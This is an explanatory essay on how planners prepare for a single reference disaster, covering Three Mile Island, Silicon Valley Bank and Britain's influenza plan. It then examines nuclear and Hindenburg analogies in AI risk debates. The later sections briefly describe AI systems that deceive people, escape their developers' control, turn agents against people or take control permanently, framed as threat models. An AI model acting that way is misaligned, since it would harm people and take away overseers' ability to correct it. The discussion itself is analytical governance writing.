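In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the risk of extinction from natural causes, using the fact that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the yearly chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, and that survivorship bias is unlikely to change these limits much. They add that the limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war.

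## Preparing for the previous disaster: reactor design, bank stress tests and pandemic plans

Planners cannot prepare for every danger, so they usually choose one or a few events and ask whether their defences would cope. A *reference scenario* is the imagined event against which people check a plan, design or test. Examples include the 3.122-metre tsunami in TEPCO's original design for Fukushima Daiichi and the fire in an office fire drill.

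Once planners have chosen a scenario, it gets money and attention first, and other dangers get what is left. Engineers size pumps and walls for it, instructors train staff to handle it, and inspectors check defences against it. The scenario also becomes the standard for success, since a bank that passes its test can tell investors that it is safe.

Relying on one severe scenario can be sensible when smaller events are milder versions of it. A wall that holds back a five-metre flood will also hold back a three-metre one. This reasoning fails when a smaller event unfolds differently from the large one, or when an important quantity, such as an interest rate, moves in the opposite direction.

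### The large pipe and the stuck valve

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. Before 1979, American safety analysis centred on the most violent way of losing that water, a sudden break right through the largest pipe in the cooling system. To get a licence, companies had to show that emergency pumps could refill the reactor in time and that the containment building could withstand the burst of steam.

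No commercial reactor had ever had such a break, so engineers had to imagine the scenario, and a vivid memory cannot explain why they chose it. They reasoned that a plant able to survive the largest leak could survive any smaller one. They then used the large break as the starting point for judging other leaks, which looks like anchoring without availability. The comparison is loose, and years of hearings and calculations may have made the pipe break easy to picture too.

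Small leaks received much less attention, although they unfold differently. After a large break, the pressure collapses, the emergency systems start automatically, and the operators have little time to act. A small leak can last for hours, and in that time the operators have to work out what is happening and have many chances to make it worse.

The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that a relief valve had opened correctly when the pressure rose but stuck open when the pressure fell again, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

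The operators' other main clue, the water level in the pressurizer, was also misleading. The pressurizer, the tank beneath the valve, keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid, and the operators used its level to judge how much water the whole system held. As the pressure dropped, water around the fuel began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the early stages, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. According to the Commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators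 had left the emergency flow alone.

A very similar accident had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers found the corroded reactor lid in 2002. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose as the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency flow. There was no serious damage, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered and damaged the fuel. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another utility also spotted the problem. All three did so more than a year before Three Mile Island, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the companies that ran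 the plants.

The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in 1980 and traced the problem back to 1974, when a relief valve stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland and the operators recognised the fault within minutes. Rogovin concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not equipment.

The regulators also had a good analysis available. A large government study of reactor risks had shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe break and could have the same consequences. By 1979 American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one "should have been expected" in that time. But the NRC had not used the study systematically. Pigford, a member of the Kemeny Commission, argued in a separate statement, *Supplemental View*, that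 the accident gave no reason for new fears about reactors because analysts had already predicted this type of accident. He was right that the accident revealed no new mechanism, but it did show that a regulator could have the correct analysis and still not act on it, which was a good reason to trust its other assurances less.

The pipe-break scenario helps explain why the operators had no good instructions for a small leak, and why even the emergency procedure for a stuck valve omitted the fact that the reactor would go on leaking until someone closed the backup valve. It does not explain the misleading light or the mass of alarms, which would have been faults in any emergency.

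Preparing for a large pipe break did not save the reactor from a much smaller leak, but it did protect the people living nearby. The pumps required for the larger accident were more than powerful enough, and the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. About 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while the cooling system alone retained 500,000 times as much. The building also withstood a hydrogen burn that its designers had not expected. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not be a significant problem for weeks after a large pipe break. In the actual accident, enough hydrogen formed in the first ten hours to burn and raise the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch.

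### A bank test with interest rates falling

In a bank stress test, regulators estimate how much each large bank would lose in an imagined crisis and whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, began these tests in 2009, during the financial crisis, and has used them to decide how much capital large banks must hold.

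The Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) describes a deep recession. The table compares its main features with what actually happened in the American economy.

| | Main scenario, published early in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises to 10% by the third quarter of 2023 | Was below 4% in that quarter |
| Interest rate on three-month government debt | Stays near zero | Rose to about 4% by the last quarter of 2022 |
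| Interest rate on ten-year government debt | Falls from about 1.5% to 0.75% | Rose to nearly 4% by the end of 2022 |
| House prices | Fall 28.5% by the end of 2023 | Rose |
| Share prices | Fall 55% by the end of 2022 | Fell about 19% |

A stress scenario tests how banks would cope with a hypothetical shock, so the Fed was not wrong merely because unemployment stayed low. But interest rates moved in the opposite direction from the scenario, which matters a great deal to a bank that owns bonds. In a recession like that of 2008, the central bank cuts rates and frightened investors buy government debt, which pushes up the price of existing bonds. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about 7 per cent more if market rates fall to 0.75 per cent, but about 20 per cent less if they rise to 4 per cent. A bank with large holdings of government bonds would therefore have looked particularly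 safe in the Fed's scenario.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited the money they had raised from investors. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. As rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed it. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve compared this with the run on Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. Anyone who used the runs of 2008 as a guide would have badly underestimated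 how fast a bank could lose its deposits in 2023.

The Fed had considered rising rates. For several years it also published a milder "adverse" scenario, and the version the Dallas Fed (2012) circulated to banks had a sudden burst of inflation and rapidly rising rates. The Federal Reserve's *2015 Supervisory Scenarios for Annual Stress Tests Required under the Dodd-Frank Act* came even closer to the later events, with an adverse scenario in which short-term rates rose to 5.25 per cent and customers moved deposits to accounts that paid more. The banks did well in that scenario. Their combined capital ratio, which compares capital with assets weighted by risk, fell only from 11.9 to 10.8 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2015).

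The Federal Reserve's adverse scenario for the next year's tests, in 2016, had slightly falling prices and short-term rates near zero. A 2018 law removed the requirement for an adverse scenario. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, dropped its own in 2019, saying it had provided "limited incremental information", as the law firm Orrick (2019) reported. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* show that the three-month rate fell or stayed near zero in the main scenario of every test from 2019 to 2023. In the last of these scenarios, which the Federal Reserve (2023) released a month before SVB failed, the rate fell from 4 per cent to almost zero. A separate part of the 2022 test did include rising rates, but it applied only to banks with large trading businesses.

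So the regulators had tested for the danger, found that the large banks would cope, and moved on. Professional forecasts, as well as the memory of 2008, gave reason to expect low rates. The 2022 test's baseline followed those forecasts, and in it the three-month rate rose only to about 1.5 per cent by early 2025. That summer the American Bankers Association's *2022 stress test results and emerging headwinds* (2022) pointed out that mortgage and other lending rates had already passed their levels in the stress scenario, but also that the rapid rate rises of 1994 had not led to more bank failures. The savings and loan crisis was a less comforting precedent. Around 1980, rising rates had ruined many American lenders that took short-term deposits and made long-term, fixed-rate mortgage loans, a mismatch much like SVB's.

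SVB's first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024, so the bank had no results that could have misled anyone. The Fed calculated that SVB would have faced annual tests from 2020 without the 2018 law and the looser rules that followed in 2019. Those tests might not have helped, since the main scenarios in those years had short-term interest rates near zero. Other rules lost in those changes would probably have been more useful. They would have required SVB to run its own tests for its particular weaknesses and to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In February 2023, the bank would have been about $14 billion short of the amount needed to cover those withdrawals.

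The old rules would also have made SVB count losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent. But its larger losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, and SVB didn't have to count those under either set of rules. Even a stress test that assumed rising rates could have missed much of the damage if it used the same accounting.

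SVB's managers made matters worse. The bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the managers changed their assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which made the risk look smaller, and removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose. The Fed's examiners saw many of these problems but acted slowly. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action over the bank's management, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

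Part of the delay resembles anchoring. When SVB grew large enough to need a new team of supervisors in 2021, the satisfactory rating it had received as a smaller bank "set the default view", in the words of the Federal Reserve review, and made a downgrade harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes an argument that the ordinary supervision applied to every bank was more likely to catch SVB's problems than the special rules for large banks. The evidence mostly supports this argument. The choice of stress scenario contributed less to the failure than bad management, slow supervision and looser rules. It may still have encouraged supervisors to see credit losses as the main danger, but the review does not establish that.

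### Britain's influenza plan

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. In 2019 experts in Britain and abroad had widely regarded the country as one of the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

The strategy assumed that a new influenza virus would spread through the country whatever the government did. It therefore called for treating the sick, distributing antiviral drugs, vaccinating people once a vaccine existed, and keeping daily life as normal as possible. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill, and it asked local planners to prepare for as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks.

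The 2009 influenza pandemic affected the strategy less obviously. That July, officials warned that it might kill 65,000 people in Britain, but the official toll was 457. The government was left with millions of unused doses of vaccine, and critics accused it of overreacting. The 2011 strategy kept a severe worst case but put more emphasis on matching the response to the severity of the virus. The mild pandemic probably made officials wary of drastic measures and confirmed their habit of planning for influenza, but it doesn't seem to have lowered their estimate of how bad influenza could be. It was also a kind of near miss, in which drugs and a vaccine were available within months and the health service coped.

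The strategy left out other kinds of virus, including coronaviruses, although the coronavirus SARS had infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly a tenth of them. Another coronavirus, MERS, appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012, the year after the strategy, and has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. The government still based its only pandemic strategy on influenza. Britain had only nine cases and three deaths from the two diseases combined. The government's 2017 public risk register predicted up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, compared with 20,000 to 750,000 from pandemic influenza. The first figure looks very much like an estimate that started from SARS and MERS and was raised only a little.

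Ministers virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. Officials stopped testing most people outside hospital in mid-March 2020 because they did not have enough tests. On 23 March the government ordered people to stay at home, which the strategy had not prepared for. By June 2023, Covid-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK. The planners' overall level of concern had been about right, as they were roughly correct about how many people a pandemic could kill, but they prepared for the wrong virus and so misjudged what the country would need.

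Hallett accepts that putting influenza first was understandable, because it was the biggest predictable threat, but objects to the near exclusion of everything else. Planning for the wrong pandemic is only part of the explanation, because she also found that Britain was ill prepared for *any* catastrophic emergency. Public services were already close to capacity, responsibility for planning was divided confusingly among many organisations, and advisers tended to agree with one another. A system for testing and contact tracing could have helped against a severe influenza pandemic too, because people can spread influenza before they feel ill. The most damaging assumption was probably that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so the government could only deal with the consequences.

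British officials also had a warning in 2016, when they ran a small exercise, called Alice, in which MERS reached England. Participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and supplies of protective clothing, and asked for a briefing on South Korea's recent outbreak. The exercise led to little change, and Hallett lists the failure to learn from exercises and earlier outbreaks among the system's main faults.

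### Memories that helped

South Korea had a real outbreak of the kind that the British exercise simulated. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East, and it spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. After heavy criticism of the government, the country changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and health investigators could use phone and bank-card records to trace contacts. When Covid-19 appeared, South Korea approved its first commercial test in early February 2020 and was soon testing thousands of people a day. By the end of that year, about 900 of its 52 million people had died of the disease, compared with over 70,000 of the UK's 67 million.

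Taiwan suffered badly from SARS in 2003 and set up a central command for epidemics the next year. On 31 December 2019, its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 first spread. Taiwan recorded only seven Covid-19 deaths in 2020.

Experience of an earlier outbreak does not explain all of this success. New Zealand had no serious outbreak of SARS or MERS, yet it closed its borders early and had very few deaths in 2020. Canada's record suggests that experience is not always enough. SARS killed 44 people there in 2003, and official investigators published long reports on what had gone wrong. Ontario bought about 55 million masks but let most of them expire. More than 15,000 Canadians died of Covid-19 in 2020, a much higher rate than in South Korea, though well below Britain's. South Korea's earlier outbreak came only five years before the pandemic,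 while Canada's came 17 years before, so the fading concern that Gallagher saw in flood insurance may explain part of the difference.

SARS was also misleading in one respect, because people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, while Covid-19 spread widely through people who felt healthy. Checking travellers for fever had therefore worked fairly well against SARS, but a government that had prepared only to repeat its SARS response would have missed many people infected with Covid-19. South Korea and Taiwan did better because they had also built laboratories, legal powers and teams of contact tracers, which they could use against a virus that behaved differently.

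Success at containing a virus also does not prepare a government for when containment fails. Hong Kong, where SARS killed 299 people, kept Covid-19 deaths very low for two years, and many of its oldest residents saw little reason to be vaccinated. When the more contagious Omicron variant spread in early 2022, about 9,000 people died within a few months, and the death rate was one of the highest in the world at that time.

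The banks' preparations for another 2008 also proved useful in 2020. The largest American banks had roughly doubled their capital ratios since early 2009, mainly because of the stress tests and other new rules. In April 2020 unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent, well above the 10 per cent in the Fed's scenario, because governments had closed much of the economy to slow the virus. Nobody had designed the tests for such a shutdown. No large American bank failed, and the banks could go on lending. Congress and the Fed also spent or lent trillions of dollars to support households, companies and markets, so the banks never had to absorb the full losses themselves. The extra capital helped, but nobody knows how the banks would have done without the rescue.

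### What separates help from harm

The preparations that worked dealt with a step common to many different accidents. A containment building holds in radioactive material whether the leak is small or large. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whether a housing crash or a virus caused it, and a laboratory that can produce a test for one new virus can usually produce a test for another. By contrast, antiviral drugs for influenza do nothing against a coronavirus, and operators who have learned only about large pipe breaks may not recognise a small one.

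Capital can absorb any kind of loss, but a bank may still hold too little of it if regulators use a single scenario to set the amount. In the recession imagined in the Fed's stress tests, risky loans would go bad, so a bank that made them needed more capital. Interest rates would also fall, raising the value of the bank's government bonds, so the scenario gave regulators no reason to require capital against those bonds.

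Narrow preparation can still be right when planners have good reason to expect a particular event. Suppose a health ministry can afford either a stock of drugs that would prevent half the deaths in an influenza pandemic and none in any other, or a testing system that would prevent a third of the deaths in any respiratory pandemic. If all pandemics were equally deadly, the drugs would be the better choice when the next pandemic had more than a two-in-three chance of being influenza. Hallett lists six respiratory pandemics between 1889 and 2010. Five were influenza, and the other, the earliest, may have been a coronavirus. If the next pandemic had a five-in-six chance of being influenza, the drugs would prevent about 42 per cent of expected deaths and the testing system 33 per cent.

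On these invented numbers, a ministry would be right to put influenza first, but it would rarely have to spend everything on one measure. The first million doses go to the people most likely to die, so later doses save fewer lives, and at some point the next pound does more good if spent on a laboratory. Britain's mistake was to plan for almost nothing but influenza, even after two dangerous coronaviruses had appeared within ten years.

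Organisations also differ in what they do with evidence that does not fit their scenario. The Davis-Besse memo, SVB's unresolved findings and Exercise Alice all warned somebody in authority before the disaster. Those people had other work to do, and because their scenario left out the danger, they had no reason to treat it as urgent. South Korea's officials, by contrast, had just been through a public failure, and legislators gave them new powers while people still remembered it.

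Guarding against a neglected danger can take very little. At Three Mile Island the pumps were already running, and the operators needed only a clear instruction not to turn them down, which engineers had been requesting for more than a year. By contrast, Britain would have needed laboratories and trained staff to test and trace on a large scale, and SVB would have had to give up some profit to protect itself against rising interest rates.

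## Arguments that compare AI to Chernobyl, the Hindenburg and other disasters

AI has not yet had a catastrophe that everyone recognises, so people who argue about its dangers compare it to disasters involving other technologies, most often Chernobyl. Scientists, executives and investors cite nuclear accidents to support opposite policies, and some of them compare little more than the size of the shock.

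### Who uses which disaster

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". According to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026), he imagined an AI-powered attack on energy supplies that brought down power grids or the world financial system for a long time, though not necessarily a nuclear accident. He thought the world could recover, and that the shock would make its leaders take notice.

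The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a grimmer version of this idea, which he heard from the head of an AI company whom he did not name. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, this executive considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because "that would get governments to regulate". In Russell's fuller account from July 2026, which Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the executive expected that without such a disaster, governments would not regulate until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. The executive was comparing only these two outcomes. Russell himself wants a third, in which governments set acceptable levels of risk before anything goes wrong.

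Other people in the industry fear for AI's reputation. *The Economist* reported that AI executives worried about a Chernobyl-style event, according to Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. Tangermann also quotes Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, who told *The Guardian* in 2026 that the Hindenburg disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and that AI could face a similar moment. The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire in front of newsreel cameras while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died.

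Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, also published by the think tank CNAS (2025), uses nuclear accidents to argue for light regulation now, on the grounds that a large AI disaster would turn the public against AI and lead to much heavier rules. It recommends keeping the government's AI testing experts and setting up a central system for reporting AI incidents. As evidence, it cites an analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, although American reactor orders had nearly stopped before the accident.

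The investor Marc Andreessen blames regulation for nuclear power's decline. In a 2023 talk, reported in Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*, he warned against applying the ideas behind nuclear regulation to AI. He was referring to the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. He said it "did not work well for the technology it was invented for", though historians usually trace the principle to German environmental law rather than nuclear power. His complaint fits Germany's closure of working reactors better than the collapse in American reactor orders, which had mainly economic causes.

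### The argument from a first accident

A *warning shot* is an AI incident with limited harm that people take as evidence of a larger danger. Hinton's prediction and the executive's remark to Russell both suggest that a bad but survivable event could lead to better policy. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. People will notice a serious AI accident and trace it to AI.
2. They will take it as evidence about more advanced AI.
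3. Governments will act.
4. Their action will reduce the main danger.

The argument fails if any of these four claims is false. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed, so a story with four plausible steps can sound more convincing than it should.

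Users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, debated most of these premises in 2022. They were responding to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a post in which a pseudonymous writer argued that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would lead to severe restrictions.

### Tracing a disaster to AI

In lc's scenario, a large technology company sells an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Customers install it in household devices, infrastructure or military equipment, where groups of agents turn against people and kill many of them. Everyone knows which company sold the product, and politicians compete to condemn it.

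Donald Hobson, a commenter, replied with a hypothetical scenario in which a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts think an AI hacked the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case against the AI, but some experts still disagree, the public is unsure, and the disaster is no longer news.

Secrecy can cause the same confusion even without a technical mystery. Tangermann describes reports that the American military used Anthropic's AI model Claude to select targets in its war with Iran. Early in that war, an American strike on an Iranian school killed more than 160 people. The military refused to say whether it had used AI to plan the attack, so the public cannot tell whether to count the deaths as an AI accident. A company would find it much harder to stay silent if its product failed in front of its customers,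 so people are most likely to trace an accident to AI when it involves a commercial product with a known seller.

### From one accident to more advanced AI

People can generalise from an accident that kills nobody, as they did after Three Mile Island. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it, according to Just Security. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, opened 12 days before the accident and may have contributed to this shift. Films about rebellious machines could similarly prepare people to take an AI accident seriously, though they could also make a true account of one sound like science fiction.

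But people who feared their local reactor after Three Mile Island were reasoning from one reactor to others much like it. For the warning-shot argument to hold, people would have to reason from an existing AI system to a more capable one that does not exist. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, objected that warnings of human extinction depended on an unproven risk that artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across most tasks) would soon emerge from language models. Someone who shares that view could see a deadly accident as a defect in one product. Leosha Trushin, another commenter on lc's post, pointed out that an unfamiliar kind of disaster has no earlier examples to suggest a limit on how bad it can be. Once it has happened, however, people may treat it as the worst that can happen, as the flood-plain managers did.

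Smaller incidents are even more ambiguous. An AI system that tries to deceive someone and fails will often look clumsy or funny, and its developer will probably fix the fault within days. People who were already worried find the attempt alarming, while sceptics see a bug that did no harm. Experiments on near misses suggest that people easily adopt the sceptics' view. Some campaigners therefore want to explain the danger to the public before any accident, so that people will understand what it means if one happens. The earthquake scientists in Birkland's study similarly had proposals ready before an earthquake struck.

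### Government action after a shock

People who doubt that governments would act often cite Covid-19, which killed millions without leading to strong measures against the next pandemic. lc considers this a poor comparison, because most people saw Covid-19 as a natural event and had no company to blame. Nuclear accidents have an obvious culprit, and American regulation after Three Mile Island was strict. Some commenters replied that Covid-19 may have come from a laboratory. If it did, it was a man-made disaster, and the dispute over its cause protected those responsible.

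A commenter called Bucky suggested other reasons why Three Mile Island led to more regulation than Covid-19. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own territory by itself, but it needs other countries' help to prevent a pandemic. Nuclear rules also reduce future growth, which voters hardly notice, whereas preparing for a pandemic costs public money. AI is like a pandemic in that a system built abroad can do harm anywhere, but like nuclear power in that regulating it would reduce future growth. Bucky expected a large AI disaster to bring strong rules, but thought that small disasters were more likely and would not lead to them.

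Events in 2026 fit that prediction so far. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" after a series of incidents that included the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. None of these incidents did harm on the scale of Chernobyl, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to one that did. Hinton expected "world leaders other than Trump" to take notice, which is an important exception because several of the leading AI companies are American.

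The atomic bomb is a harder test, because nobody could doubt what had destroyed Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts how, after the bombing, governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968, more than two decades after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that it became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* likewise considers it too simple to say that the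 shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop proliferation.

### Rules that miss the main danger

The disaster Hinton expects soon is different from the one he fears most. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that he told Channel 4 News there is a significant chance that AI will exterminate humanity, and that people are making far too little effort to work out how to live alongside a super-intelligent AI. After a long blackout, a government would probably start by protecting its power stations. That would be worth doing, but it would not show anyone how to control a machine much cleverer than its designers.

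On LessWrong, a commenter called TekhneMakre argued that banning whatever caused one big accident would not slow research towards advanced AI very much, because laboratories could rename the work or move it abroad. Another commenter noted that nuclear regulation had largely spared the military, and imagined a government that stopped the public from buying powerful chips while AI laboratories carried on. Jackson Wagner feared that new rules would shut down the most advanced projects while others continued abroad or in secret, with a lower chance of making AI safe.

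In reply, lc conceded that a narrow ban might delay advanced AI only a little, but argued that moving research abroad is harder than it sounds. Researchers and funding were concentrated in a few countries, and China had jailed scientists over gene editing after pressure from the medical establishment in other countries. Some restrictions might also make laboratories safer by forcing them to keep their results secret and improve their security.

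Much of this disagreement depends on hardware. One commenter argued that regulation would be difficult if anyone could build dangerous AI on an old laptop, but could work well if only large corporations could afford the equipment. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that computing power is the nearest equivalent. Training the most advanced models still takes enormous data centres, which supports lc's side of the argument, though controls on training will not recover a finished model once someone has copied it.

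The two sides disagreed less than the title of lc's post suggests. Rob Bensinger, who thought the title too confident, said that a warning shot could either delay dangerous AI or bring it sooner. He doubted that it could turn a civilisation failing badly at AI safety into one that handled the problem reasonably. He expected an accident to make the difference only if the world was already close to succeeding, and lc agreed. The forum debate therefore gives some reason to expect regulation after a major disaster, but much less reason to expect that regulation to be enough.

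### What the comparisons assume about AI

Chernobyl happened at one site and released radiation that instruments could detect. Investigators could work out how the reactor had exploded, and because reactors can't be copied quickly, engineers had time to modify the others of its type. Anyone who expects to learn from an AI disaster in the same way assumes it would share most of these features. Anyone who uses Three Mile Island as the comparison also assumes that something like a containment building would limit the harm even after the operators had lost control.

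The Hindenburg comparison assumes that people can do without the technology. By 1937 aeroplanes were about to take over long-distance passenger travel, and Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. Even after the disaster, the US Navy flew more than 100 airships in the Second World War. AI has no obvious replacement, so a single horrifying accident would more likely end some of its uses than all of them.

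The table compares Chernobyl with three threat models for AI.

| | Where it starts | When people notice | Whether investigators can find the cause | How fast it can spread or recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | One plant | Within days | Yes | Slowly, since reactors take years to build |
| Contained technical accident, such as an AI fault that cuts off a city's water | One operator | Almost at once | Usually, if the operator keeps good records | Quickly if others use the same model, but they can switch it off |
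| Deliberate misuse, such as a pathogen made with AI's help | Wherever the attacker works | Perhaps after it has spread widely | Perhaps not, if the AI gave advice in private | As fast as the infection |
| Gradual loss of human oversight | Many organisations at once | Possibly at no particular moment | There may be no single cause | It is widespread before it looks dangerous |

Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* gives the shutdown of a water system or an electricity grid as an example of what could happen if AI companies keep losing control of their models. The water failure is the closest match to past disasters, because investigators could examine the records and other operators could disconnect the same model until its developer had repaired it. Even so, the comparison assumes slow replication, and software can be copied quickly.

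Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all AI leaders, when asked privately which AI risk worries them most, name a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop, a scenario Axios calls plausible but not likely. Such an outbreak would not closely resemble Chernobyl, because doctors might identify the pathogen without ever learning that a chatbot had helped someone make it. New rules would then probably cover laboratories but not AI.

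If people lose oversight of AI gradually, there may be no accident to learn from. Suppose a bank lets an AI system recommend loans, then approve them, then check its own approvals, and each change saves money without causing a visible problem. If thousands of organisations do the same, people could lose the practical ability to overrule their AI systems, with no event that would prompt a public inquiry.

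Society can learn from a first accident only if it survives the accident and understands what caused it. A city can do both after its water supply fails. The survivors of an engineered pandemic might never learn that AI was involved, and if a super-intelligent AI took control permanently, nobody could use even a perfect explanation of the mistake. This is why the executive in Russell's story could regard a Chernobyl as good news. But nobody can ensure that the smaller disaster comes first, which is a reason not to rely on one.

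### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

Critics of nuclear analogies often point out that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software with thousands of uses, it changes quickly, and private companies lead its development. Hatz tested this objection by looking at how researchers use the comparison. She searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up references in what she found. She included the 43 works that focused on AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and made recommendations.

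Hatz sorted them into four groups. The first covers the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists tried to keep their fission research secret. The second covers rivalry between states, including a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that countries could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The third covers treaties and institutions, often an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fourth and newest draws on the regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Accidents matter most in this group, while the others mostly concern weapons and international control.

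She mainly finds that researchers use the analogy in three ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals behave. They treat failed plans, such as the Baruch Plan, as warnings. They also use the analogy to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments have seriously considered similar ones before. Differences between the technologies can also be useful. For example, inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can monitor software, so several researchers have proposed tracking advanced chips instead.

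This is a good answer to the objection that AI isn't similar enough to nuclear technology. It is weaker evidence that the analogy improves policy, because Hatz selected works that already used the analogy to make recommendations, and she did not test whether any of the recommendations worked. She also passes on the researchers' warnings that nuclear history happened only once and that nobody can rerun it to see what a different policy would have done.

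Nuclear safety offers some practical ideas for AI, whether or not AI ever has its own Chernobyl. OpenAI's former safety lead called for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before companies release advanced models (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest, and recommends they regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. American reactor owners set up their inspection body after Three Mile Island for much the same reason.

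Some of the proposals Hatz reviews would require AI companies to act before an accident. Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that certain risks are below a preset limit, as nuclear operators must, so that regulators do not have to prove danger first. Ortega recommends that developers decide beforehand which events they must report. That would make it harder for a company to dismiss an embarrassing failure as just a bug.

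## How people generalise from one AI failure to others

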